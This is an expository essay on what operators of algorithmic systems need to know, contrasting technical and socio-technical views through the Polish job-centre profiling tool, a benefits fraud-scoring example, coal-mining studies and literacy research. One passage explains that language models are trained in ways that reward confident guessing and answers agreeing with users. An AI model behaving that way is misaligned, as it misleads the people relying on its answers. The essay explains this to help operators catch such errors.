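# What operators of algorithmic systems need to know: technical understanding and socio-technical competence

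## What does it mean for an operator to be literate?

Operator literacy is the knowledge a person needs to work with an automated system and to notice and correct its mistakes. It is relevant wherever an organisation uses software in a decision but keeps a person involved, as when a caseworker looks at a risk score before opening an investigation, or a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspect area. Employers and legislators often rely on that person as a safeguard, and whether this works depends partly on what the person knows. Researchers disagree about whether it is more important to understand algorithms and data or the procedures, incentives and workplace culture around the software.

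### Operators and algorithmic systems

From here on, an operator is a person who uses an automated system at work or whose job is to check and overrule its outputs. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines the word more narrowly, as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. That is a fair description of what an operator should be, but it leaves out untrained clerks who sign off results all day, and they are a large part of the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the operator, who does a task with the system, from the overseer, who monitors how the task goes. In its hospital example, one radiologist uses software to check a head scan for bleeding, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Both count as operators here, though the first has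 a single patient and little time, while the second can look for patterns across many patients.

An algorithmic system is software that scores, recommends, decides or acts, together with the people, data and rules around it. The software need not involve AI and can be as simple as a table of points. Because the system includes people and rules, a wrong result can come from a badly worded form or a manager's target as well as from the code.

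Some systems make decisions themselves, such as software that blocks a card payment on its own. Others, usually called decision support, make recommendations, such as software that shows a bank employee a fraud score and leaves the blocking to the employee. A recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it, so decision support seems to leave the human in charge.

### A recommendation that worked like a decision

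Polish job centres used a decision-support tool of this kind from 2014 to 2019. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person and completed a questionnaire of 24 items, eight of which the software filled in from existing records. The software converted the answers into points and proposed one of three "profiles". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* how the third profile covered roughly a third of the unemployed and excluded them from most training and employment programmes, with no right of appeal. The counsellor could, however, change the proposed profile.

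According to ministry figures, counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report that more than half of the staff who used the tool in its first six months made no corrections. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, conclude that the tool ran almost automatically, even when counsellors knew a profile was wrong.

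Counsellors had ordinary reasons to leave a profile unchanged. Anyone who changed one had to type a justification, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019), an article from a group that investigates automated decisions, mentions lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

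A low rate of correction doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking, since they may agree with the software. In a 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one staff member at each of 190 job centres what they did when an automatic result seemed wrong. Nine percent never corrected it and another 24% mostly left it alone, while 58% corrected it always or most of the time. So about a third usually accepted a result they thought was mistaken. These answers were self-reported and collected five years into the system's use, when corrections had probably become more common than at the start.

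In a later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The counsellor chose which box to tick, and the software did not record why. The tool was therefore less automatic than the 0.58% suggests, but the formal check, which managers and courts could inspect, did very little. When staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to supervise it accordingly.

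### Errors, overrides and reliance

An override is an operator's decision to depart from a system's output, and making one requires more than an override button. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention in terms of a person who has both the competence and the authority to change the result.

An operator hopes to catch two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, such as a fraud warning on an honest payment. A false negative is a problem the system misses, such as a cancer that the software leaves unmarked on a mammogram. The harm from these errors differs from job to job. The false fraud warning annoys the bank's customer, while the patient whose cancer is missed may die. Operators need to know which error does more harm so they know where to look hardest.

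Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for evidence against it. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell markedly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

It is easy to apply the term "automation bias" too broadly. A Polish counsellor who believed a profile was wrong but left it unchanged because her manager disliked overrides did not show automation bias. She had evidence but saw no advantage in using it. A log of overrides would not distinguish her from a colleague who accepted the result without thinking about it, but a course on automation bias could help only the colleague.

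Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The number of overrides is a poor measure of it. Suppose a system sorts 100 applications into "eligible" and "not eligible" and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts everything leaves 10 errors. A more suspicious operator overrides 20 results, correcting 8 of the 10 errors but also reversing 12 correct results. That leaves 14 errors, 2 from the system and 12 from the operator, so the extra checking has made the outcome worse. Gaube and colleagues treat appropriate reliance as the most demanding form of oversight because it has to reduce the errors that people introduce as well as those of the system.

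### From reading to AI

Literacy first meant the ability to read and write. From the 1970s educators extended the word to computers, and they soon disagreed about whether a computer-literate person had to know how to write programs or only how to use them. Data literacy followed, meaning roughly the ability to read figures and charts and to question where they came from. Algorithmic literacy and AI literacy are the latest extensions. The newer terms keep the original assumptions that everybody needs the skill and that a course can teach it.

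Research on algorithmic literacy developed largely around social media, where researchers typically study whether people realise that software selects the posts they see. Definitions rooted in library science stress a critical awareness of what algorithms are and the ethical issues they raise. Definitions from media studies also include how people imagine an algorithm works and the tricks they use to influence it. Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2025), in *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?*, found that researchers theorise and measure the concept in very different ways. Gagrcin et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed 169 publications to try to unify the field and also noted its conceptual ambiguity.

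Duri Long and Brian Magerko proposed a widely used definition of AI literacy in 2020. It covers the abilities to evaluate AI critically, to communicate and collaborate with it, and to use it as a tool at home and at work. They intended it for the general public. The term has since entered school curricula and European law, and professions have begun to develop their own versions. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), for instance, proposes a "production literacy" for social workers who help to build or regulate AI, which consists of ordinary AI literacy plus five additions.

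None of these definitions quite fits an operator. Someone scrolling through a feed mostly bears the consequences of their own misunderstanding and can close the app, whereas an operator's misunderstanding affects a patient, a borrower or a person out of work. The operator also acts under instructions from an employer who may want the work done quickly. "Operator literacy" has no standard definition, so studies of it appear under human oversight, human factors (the study of how people work with machines), AI literacy, and the sociology of frontline work.

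### Four kinds of knowledge

These fields use different vocabularies, so this section uses one set of labels for what an operator might know. The labels are a working device and don't come from any standard or published framework. Each has an example from the Polish counsellor's job.

- **Knowledge of mechanism** is knowing how a system produces its output. The counsellor's software gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points, added them up under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" for work, and compared the totals with fixed boundaries.
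- **Knowledge of behaviour** is knowing where and how often a system is right or wrong, whether or not one knows why. A counsellor might notice that profiles of homeless people were unreliable.
- **Procedural knowledge** is knowing what to do with an output: when to check it, override it, record a doubt or pass the case to someone else. The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile if a client's attitude seemed at odds with the client's answers, and the change then required a written reason.
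- **Institutional knowledge** is knowing who set the system's goals, what the organisation rewards, and what happens to people who object. Job centres with better performance figures received extra money, which they could hand out as staff bonuses. The ministry had also tuned the scoring so that about 60% of the unemployed would land in the middle profile. A counsellor who knew this would understand that a profile partly expressed a decision about budgets.

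These kinds of knowledge overlap. The questionnaire listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless client they might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. A counsellor who has done that a few times knows something about how the system behaves and part of the mechanism behind it.

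Operators cannot see other facts about a system's behaviour from their own cases alone. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. A counsellor with five minutes per client would struggle to see this pattern and would need someone with the national figures to point it out.

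### Where the two views part

Proponents of the technical view define operator literacy primarily as an understanding of algorithms, data and their errors, while proponents of the socio-technical view say it must also include procedures, incentives, institutional practice and culture. Both groups want operators to know how the system behaves, and both would expect a counsellor to know how to change a profile before going into an interview. They disagree about whether understanding the mechanism or the institution contributes more to effective oversight, and about which a course should teach first.

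The argument for understanding how a system produces its output, as well as how it behaves, is that knowledge of behaviour comes from past cases. That knowledge goes out of date when the developer updates the software or the operator starts seeing a different sort of client. An operator who understands the mechanism can anticipate a failure that nobody has recorded yet. *Building and Governing AI Systems* cites a version of this argument from social work, where Ahn and colleagues hold that understanding how AI works allows a practitioner to ask whether the training data (the examples from which a model learned) represent the people it will be used to assess.

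Defenders of the socio-technical view can point to the Polish job centres, where staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska trace this reluctance to policy and to how the work was organised. *How Context Matters*, which draws on the same system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the cognitive limits of the person using the system, and adds professional and technological factors to the policy and organisational ones. Teaching these counsellors the scoring formula would have given them one more reason to distrust results that many of them already distrusted.

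This example has limits, though, because the Polish tool simply added up points and the counsellors typed in most of the answers themselves, so they could often see when a result was wrong. Someone supervising a neural network that reads scans may never suspect a mistake, in which case knowing how to object doesn't help.

The socio-technical argument also has a gap. Evidence that institutions shape oversight does not show that operators do better when they know about institutions. A counsellor who learns that the ministry can review every override may well override less often. The argument depends on the further claim that such knowledge helps people object effectively, for example by writing a justification that will survive review. EDPS recommends training on how the system works, where it has failed and what the operator should do, but treats sufficient time and freedom from reprisal as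 the employer's responsibility.

The more important subject need not be taught first. Someone who believes that the institution matters more than the mechanism can still begin with the mechanism, because a general course can teach it before anyone knows which office the student will join. *Building and Governing AI Systems* suggests that technical understanding "could come first", including what a claimed accuracy figure does and does not establish. The proposal is for social workers headed for technology companies and policy institutions as well as human service organisations. A course for job-centre counsellors might reasonably start with the institution, using the case of a counsellor who has a homeless client, a list of 22 obstacles that doesn't include homelessness, and a manager who dislikes overrides.

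## What does the technical view ask operators to know?

The main statements of the technical view are lists of what people should learn about AI. Educators and officials wrote them for schoolchildren, the general public or workers in general, so anyone who trains job-centre counsellors or benefits caseworkers has to adapt them.

### Four lists

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, drew 17 competencies from a review of 150 documents, including university syllabi, textbooks and opinion polls. More than half are about how AI works. For example, a learner should know the steps of machine learning (in which software picks up patterns from examples), and that people choose and adjust the models. Only one competency is about ethics. This emphasis partly reflects their sources, since they wanted to learn what AI experts think other people should know, and most existing teaching concentrated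 on how AI works. They don't think most users need to program. They also cite research in which people were overwhelmed when shown too many of a system's inner workings.

*Five Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, a poster from the American schools initiative AI4K12, says that computers perceive the world through sensors, reason with stored representations of it, learn from data, and need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people. Its fifth idea is that AI can affect society for good or ill.

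Governments have since published frameworks with a different balance. The OECD and the European Commission launched the final AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools in June 2026. Most of its 19 competences are actions, such as deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an output. Much of the material on algorithms and data is in 16 supporting statements of background knowledge. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people commented on the draft, and that participants wanted attention to pupils' wellbeing and agency alongside technical understanding.

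In February 2026, the US Department of Labor issued a framework for workers, which *Labor Department unveils AI literacy framework* (Axios, 2026) describes as voluntary. It has five content areas, and only the first concerns how AI works. Officials state that this area requires just enough vocabulary and a good enough mental model to understand how today's tools operate, not "technical mastery". The other four cover finding uses for AI, directing it, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly.

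| Framework | Intended learners | Share on mechanism and data |
|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko | General public | 9 of 17 competencies |
| AI4K12 | American schoolchildren | 4 of 5 ideas |
| AILit Framework | Primary and secondary pupils | About 4 of 19 competences, and about half of the 16 knowledge statements |
| Department of Labor | American workers | 5 of 25 examples |

These counts involve some judgement because, for example, an item on bias concerns both data and society. The newer frameworks devote a smaller share of their items to mechanism, but they also have different audiences, so these four lists don't establish a trend.

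None of them is a very good fit for someone who handles risk scores. The Department of Labor focuses mainly on generative AI, software that produces content such as text and images. It mentions risk assessments as one use of AI, but none of its 25 examples deals with error rates or cut-off scores. A benefits caseworker who followed its guidance would learn more about writing prompts than about what a fraud flag means.

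### Data, proxies and scores

Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores every new claim on how likely it is to be false, and flags the highest-scoring claims for a caseworker to check. The ideas the caseworker would need to understand apply to most scoring systems.

The developer built the software from old claims that officials had marked "false" or "honest". These claims are the training data, and the caseworker should ask how officials chose which ones to investigate. If investigators spent most of their time in one district, most of the fraud they found was probably there, and the software will tend to give high scores to new claims from that district. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the software never receives the district's name, because postcodes or the address of the local office can identify the district.

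Some software follows fixed rules, and some learns from examples. In one exercise in the AILit Framework, pupils sort pictures of rubbish by giving fixed rules to a classmate who plays a robot, then consider how a system could use patterns in collected data instead. Operators would benefit from knowing which kind they have. The Polish profiling tool used fixed rules, and it handled homeless people badly because its designers had left homelessness off the list. Software that learns from examples is more likely to go wrong on people who seldom appear in its training data, and a caseworker has no list to check for the gap.

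A proxy variable stands in for something the developer could not measure directly. The developer of the benefits software had no data on dishonesty itself, so it used "an investigator closed this case as fraud", which also covers some honest people who misread a form or missed a deadline. The inputs can be proxies too. Frequent changes of address may have been associated with false claims in the old data, but they are also common among people who have left a violent partner or are sleeping on friends' sofas. A caseworker who knows that address changes raise the score can ask about them before she draws a conclusion.

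She also needs to know whether the score is a probability or only a ranking. A score of 30 means a 30% chance that the claim is false if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 claims with that score turn out to be false. Many scores only rank claims, so 60 is riskier than 30 but not necessarily twice as risky. A score can also be calibrated on average but not for particular groups. For example, a score of 30 might mean a 20% risk for employees and a 40% risk for the self-employed.

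### A worked example: 100,000 claims

Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are false. The software flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flagged claims the caseworker receives, only 1,800, or about 27%, are false. The rest come from honest people. Honest claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so mistakenly flagging a small share of the honest claims produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the false ones.

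The 90% figure is the share of false claims that the software flags, not the share of its flags that are correct. Overall accuracy is no better a guide to whether a flag is correct. The software classifies 94,900 claims correctly, so its seller can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but software that never flagged any claim would classify about 98,000 correctly.

A caseworker who can do this sum treats a flag as a reason to look at the claim. She doesn't stop the payment first or open the interview with an accusation, because the claimant is probably honest. Checking flagged claims is still the best use of her time, because a flagged claim is about 13 times as likely to be false as one picked at random, and only about one in 470 unflagged claims is false.

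She can also compare her own results with this calculation, which predicts about 18 false claims among 67 flagged ones. If she finds five, that is too few to put down to luck, and the software is probably doing worse than its seller promised. If she finds 60, she may have an unusual batch, or she may be treating the flag as evidence. She would also want to know where the 90% came from. An office that investigates only flagged claims will never find the 200 false ones the software missed, and nobody can tell what share of false claims the software catches without checking some of the claims it did not flag.

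The threshold is the score above which the software flags a claim, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose the office raises it so that the software flags 70% of false claims and 1% of honest ones. There are now 1,400 correct flags and 980 wrong ones, so about 59% of flags are right. The higher threshold spares 3,920 honest people a check but lets another 400 false claims through, though to the caseworker it may look as though the software has improved. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good exchange, because the answer depends on what a check does to an honest claimant and what a false claim costs.

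Drift is a change over time in the cases a system handles or in how well it handles them. Suppose the office tightens its application rules and the share of false claims falls from 2% to 0.5%, while the software still flags 90% of false claims and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 claims, it now flags 450 correctly and 4,975 wrongly, so only about 8% of flags are right. The number of flagged claims has fallen by only about a fifth, so the caseworker can't easily tell from her workload that each flag is now much less likely to be right. She would have to keep count of how many she confirms.

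### Why fluent text can be false

The same caseworker may use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to summarise a file or draft a letter. Its mistakes usually come without a score and read as smoothly as its correct sentences. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers begin their explanation with the first stage of training, when developers fit a model to a huge body of text so that it produces similar text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If someone's birthday appears once in the text or not at all, the model has little basis for preferring it to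 any other date. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they would expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A language model would produce false statements even if its training text contained no errors. The proof compares producing valid statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Sorting is easier, and a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly double its error rate when it sorts. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, sorting is close to guesswork, so the model will also write false statements.

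Developers then refine the model, partly to remove such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues call their remedy "socio-technical" because it means changing the tests on which developers compete.

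*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. This is of little use to an operator because it doesn't establish where errors occur or how often. The second is that developers refine models using the preferences of human raters, who tend to like answers that agree with them. A caseworker who understands this would know to give less weight to a yes if she asked "This claim looks false, doesn't it?" than if she asked a neutral question.

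### Why teach this to operators?

Much of this knowledge transfers from one system to another. A caseworker who moves to a bank or a hospital can do the same calculation there with different numbers, but knowing which claims her old office's software gets wrong will be of little use. Some technical teaching goes out of date quickly, though, and a course built on data and error rates should last longer than one built on what AI cannot do. An earlier version of the AI4K12 poster, AAAI's *5 Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, said AI lacked the conversational capabilities "of even a child". The current version says large language models have helped make natural conversation possible.

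Technical knowledge also makes operators less dependent on their employer's account of the system. If a manager believes that 95% accuracy is a reason to follow the flags, a caseworker can work out for herself that it isn't. She still needs the 2%, 90% and 5% figures, which the office or the seller holds, but she knows to ask for them and can notice when her own cases don't fit them.

Operators may also meet faults that nobody has listed. Suppose the benefits office introduces an online form that leaves "previous address" blank unless the claimant opens a second page. In the training data, a blank usually meant that the claimant had refused to answer, and false claims often had one. Within a week the number of flags doubles. A caseworker who understands that the software compares new claims with old ones may connect the flags with the form, while a colleague who knows only the software's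 past record could see that something had changed but would have less idea where to look. This example shows how technical knowledge could help, but only experiments can establish whether operators who take a course use it this way.

People also form theories about how software works, whether or not anyone teaches them. Long and Magerko cite research on these "folk theories", which affect how people use a system even when the theories are wrong. A caseworker who wrongly believes that the software uses claimants' bank statements may defer to it because she thinks it has evidence she lacks. Ten minutes of training on the software's inputs would correct that belief.

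Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* put the argument for education in a wider context by identifying three sources of opacity, or reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached a result. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. People may be technically illiterate, meaning they cannot read code or follow what it does. Machine learning may also work at such a scale, and so differently from human reasoning, that even a skilled person with the code cannot follow it.

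Burrell's distinction supports the technical view but limits it. Education can reduce technical illiteracy, but if the seller refuses to reveal which inputs the benefits software uses, the caseworker needs a disclosure rule or a better contract. A course could help her see that the seller is withholding information, and perhaps stop her from blaming her own ignorance.

### When specialists cannot explain the output either

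Opacity from scale leads to the objection that a two-day course won't enable a caseworker to explain in detail why a large language model produced a particular sentence. The people who build these models often can't do so even after years of work.

Defenders of the technical view can reply that an operator can understand how often a system is wrong without understanding its internals. The calculation for the benefits office used no facts about what happens inside the software, so it would be the same for a neural network, a table of points or a clerk's intuition.

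Outsiders can measure language models in the same way, by asking questions and counting the answers. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced its factual-knowledge test in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In its latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share on which it guessed instead of declining. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless, so an operator needs both figures.

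Error rates describe groups of cases, so a caseworker who knows that 27% of flags are right still doesn't know whether the one on her desk is right. A general test of factual knowledge also doesn't measure how often a model misquotes housing regulations, so someone has to test it on those regulations to find out.

Accepting this reply also means giving up part of the technical view. If error rates are enough, an operator mainly needs knowledge of behaviour and some arithmetic, and can do without most of what the school posters cover about sensors and representations. The best remaining reason to learn about the mechanism is that a rough understanding of it lets an operator predict where errors will occur. The account by Kalai and colleagues implies that models will do worse on rare, arbitrary facts than on anything with a pattern, though it doesn't explain why a model gave one wrong birthday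 rather than another. A caseworker who knows this can skim the spelling in a draft letter and concentrate on looking up the regulation number and court case it cites.

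## What does the socio-technical view add?

A caseworker who works out that only 27% of the flags she receives are correct has learned something important about the software. She may still not know whether she can pay a flagged claim after a quick look, whether her manager will count that against her, or what her colleagues do with their flags. Proponents of the socio-technical view treat knowing these things as part of operator literacy. They draw on two older bodies of research, one on coal mining in post-war Britain and one on reading and writing, and on later work that applies similar ideas to algorithms.

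### Machines and work groups in the mines

In the late 1940s Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity wasn't keeping pace and absenteeism averaged 20%. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls starting work on the problem in 1949 with Ken Bamforth, a former miner and his colleague at the Tavistock Institute, a research centre in London. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had handled every stage of mining and managed themselves. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, many men worked along one long coal face, each doing a single task, and supervisors coordinated them. In a 1951 paper, Trist and Bamforth linked the new method's disappointing results to the break-up of the old groups.

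They had also visited a Yorkshire pit where miners in a new seam had gone back to self-managing groups, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board objected to any mention of this pit in the paper because it feared that publicity would raise expectations elsewhere. The visit gave Trist the idea that a workplace is a "socio-technical system", whose results depend on how well the equipment and the organisation of people fit each other.

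A later study in Durham produced better measurements. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces in the same seam, where the men used the same cutting technology but were organised differently.

| | Conventional face | "Composite" face |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 38 | 41 |
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Working time spent outside the main tasks | 32% | Under 1% |
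| Absence | 20% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Pay explains much of the difference. On the conventional face, the men who cut the coal earned by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some for the next group to dig out. Men on a later shift received extra pay for clearing it, so they didn't object. About a quarter of all working time went on jobs that one group had made for another. On the composite face, the whole team shared one payment and rotated between tasks, and this extra work almost disappeared.

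The people involved had not noticed the pattern. Managers had recommended the conventional face to the researchers as a normal one, and at first refused to believe that the way its team was organised was holding it back. Trist and colleagues thought the miners' collusion was also largely unwitting. People can evidently work in an institution for years without understanding its incentives, which is a reason to teach those incentives explicitly.

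Part of the difference in output came from worse haulage at the conventional face. Adjusting for that raises its output from 67% to 78% of potential. Trist and colleagues warn that they compared only one face of each type, and that the best conventional faces would outperform the weakest composite ones. They trusted the direction of the result more than its size. Pay, job rotation and group size also differed between the faces, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Fewer factors differed in a second comparison, between two composite teams in the same pit with the same pay agreement, but the effect was much smaller. The team whose members swapped jobs more freely consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal.

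A more basic limit for operator literacy is that nobody taught the Durham miners how their organisation worked. They got better results because their work was arranged differently, so the study is better evidence for redesigning jobs than for teaching operators about institutions.

### Literacy as a skill and as a practice

Brian Street, a British anthropologist, gave the socio-technical view much of its vocabulary for talking about literacy. He distinguished two models. In the "autonomous" model, literacy is a neutral skill that is the same everywhere and benefits the people who acquire it. In the "ideological" model, which Street preferred, people always read and write as part of some social activity, and some people's ways of reading and writing carry more prestige than others'. "Ideological" here means involving values and power, not propaganda.

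The difference affects how one would approach a literacy programme. In a published conversation, Street, Lea and Lillis discuss planners who assume that a community is illiterate and needs a course. Street advises looking first at what people there already do with writing. The same advice would apply to the Polish job centres. A counsellor who knows which box to tick for a homeless client when the form has no box for homelessness might still score low on a test of AI vocabulary.

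Many psychologists had believed that learning to read and write makes people better at abstract thought. Their evidence usually came from comparing children who went to school with children who didn't, so they couldn't separate the effect of literacy from the other effects of schooling. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the two by studying the Vai, a people of north-west Liberia who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25% of Vai men could read it, and they had learned it from one another without professional teachers.

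Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. On sorting objects and verbal reasoning, people who could read the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all, while people with more years of school did better. Vai readers did slightly better on some tests of knowledge about language, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But how well someone did on one of these language tests barely predicted how they would do on another.

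After a year the researchers changed their approach. They saw that people used the script mostly to write letters, record gifts at funerals and keep accounts, and they designed new tests around the skills these jobs seemed to need. In one test they taught people a simple board game, then asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who read Vai gave much fuller explanations. They also tended to begin by announcing what they were about to describe, as the writer of a Vai letter does. In another test people listened to recorded sentences in which the speaker paused between syllables. Vai readers have to piece words together from unspaced syllables, and the advanced readers understood these recordings better than anyone else. They had no advantage when the speaker paused between whole words instead.

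Scribner and Cole concluded that reading and writing have mental effects, but that these effects are closely tied to what people use the skills for. They called literacy a "practice", meaning a goal-directed series of activities that uses a particular technology and particular knowledge. Writing a letter and analysing a text are different practices that exercise different skills.

The men who learned the script weren't randomly selected, so those who explained the game well may already have been good communicators. But general talent doesn't easily explain the syllable test, because a generally better listener should have done well on the whole words too.

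An operator's course might work in the same way. Someone who practises writing prompts may get better at that without getting better at judging a risk score. In a companion article, *Unpackaging literacy* (1978), Scribner and Cole complained that researchers had modelled all writing on the school essay and so underestimated the skill involved in other kinds of writing. Long and Magerko's competencies and the AI4K12 poster are open to a similar complaint, because their content came largely from experts and classrooms rather than from watching people work with scores.

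The Vai results also offer some support to the technical view. Schooling was associated with better scores on a wide range of tests, which Scribner and Cole attributed to pupils getting a lot of practice in treating a particular problem as an example of a general type. The caseworker's calculation about flags requires the same skill. However, Scribner and Cole did not assume that people would use these school skills outside school.

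### From mines and letters to algorithms

The anthropologist Nick Seaver argued in *Algorithms as culture* (2017) that researchers should stop picturing an algorithm as a fixed formula that culture surrounds and influences. The algorithm people encounter in practice includes the engineers who keep adjusting it, the targets they adjust it to meet and the staff who interpret the results. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018), Seaver discussed Conway's Law, the programmers' maxim that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. Suppose a supplier has one team build a benefits office's housing checks and another build its income checks, and the teams seldom talk. A claimant who moves house to start a new job may then be flagged twice for a single event. A caseworker who knows about the two teams won't count the second flag as extra evidence.

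In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2017), the geographer Rob Kitchin argued that algorithms are contextual, so the same code can do different things in different places. A score of 80 might lead to a phone call in one benefits office and a suspended payment in another. Even if the software's error rate were the same in both, a false positive would do much more harm in the second.

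Andrew Selbst and colleagues addressed a similar argument to computer scientists in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists work by abstraction, leaving out detail to make problems manageable. The paper describes five "traps" they can fall into when the detail they leave out is social.

The framing trap is to draw the boundary of the system too tightly, usually around the software. A developer might show that the benefits software makes equally few mistakes about two ethnic groups. If caseworkers then investigate flagged claims from one group more aggressively, the results are still unequal. The portability trap is to assume that software will work in a new setting because it worked in an old one. Software that learned from claims in a large city might treat a farm worker's seasonal income as suspicious. The formalism trap is to replace a disputed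 idea such as fairness with a formula. A claimant may care most about having a chance to answer an accusation, which error rates don't measure.

The other two traps concern the decision to use software at all. New technology can change the behaviour of the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect. For instance, caseworkers who receive a ranked list every morning may stop following up their own suspicions. The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer may not be technical. If many incorrect claims come from people who misread question 14, the office could rewrite the question.

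The intended readers were system designers. An operator can't fix most of these problems, but she is well placed to notice some of them. The caseworker who interviews the farm worker, for example, will probably see the portability problem before the developer does.

Data literacy courses mostly teach people to analyse a dataset they already have. In *Data infrastructure literacy* (2018), Jonathan Gray, Carolin Gerlitz and Liliana Bounegru argued that people should also understand the arrangements that produce datasets, including who decides what to count and which categories to use, and be able to help change them. Operators are often part of these arrangements because they enter the data. When a Polish counsellor ticked "health restrictions" for a homeless client, she may have helped the client, but she also added a health problem to the ministry's records and left no sign that the form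 needed a box for homelessness. A counsellor with data infrastructure literacy would know where her entry went and whom to tell about the missing box.

Seaver, Kitchin, Selbst and Gray offer arguments and examples about what people overlook, but they did not test whether operators who learn these ideas catch more errors.

### Procedures, incentives, institutional practice and culture

"Social context" is too vague to teach, so it helps to split it into four components and attach a question to each. An operator can then find out what she still needs to learn by trying to answer these questions about her own system.

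| Component | Meaning | Question for a benefits caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | The official rules for handling an output | If I think a flag is wrong, what must I do, and who decides next? |
| Incentives | What people gain or lose by what they do, including pay, time and blame | What does it cost me, and my manager, if I spend an hour checking one flag? |
| Institutional practice | What staff routinely do, whatever the rules say | Which official steps do people here skip, and what do they do instead? |
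| Culture | Shared beliefs about what good work is and what people may say | What happened the last time someone here said the software was wrong? |

The top row is procedural knowledge, and the other three belong to institutional knowledge.

The components can conflict. In the Durham mine, the official procedure was a three-shift cycle in which each group finished its task before the next began. The pay rules gave the cutters no reason to leave a clean face, and they routinely left coal behind, which later groups cleared for extra money. The miners also believed in solidarity against management, so the groups could not openly compete over pay, and making work for one another let them avoid that conflict. The cycle was behind schedule by the end of the filling shift on 69% of days, which a new manager who had read only the rulebook would not have expected.

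An operator also has to look for the four answers in different places. She can read the procedures in a handbook. Incentives are partly on paper, in targets and bonus schemes, and partly in what managers complain about. She can learn the practice only by watching colleagues or asking them, and field studies of frontline staff describe much know-how that no handbook contains. Culture is the hardest to learn about, because people seldom state beliefs that everyone around them shares. Asking about a particular incident usually gets a better answer than asking whether the office has an open culture.

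### Can anyone teach or test this?

The procedures and incentives that the socio-technical view covers can mostly be taught and tested, although critics call the view too vague for either. A trainer can give a caseworker a plainly mistaken flag and see whether she gets the claim paid and the mistake recorded. The trainer can also ask which of two actions would hurt the office's monthly figures. Scribner and Cole's later tests are a good model because the researchers first watched what people did and then tested the skills it required. Airlines already train crew members to challenge a captain and assess them in simulators.

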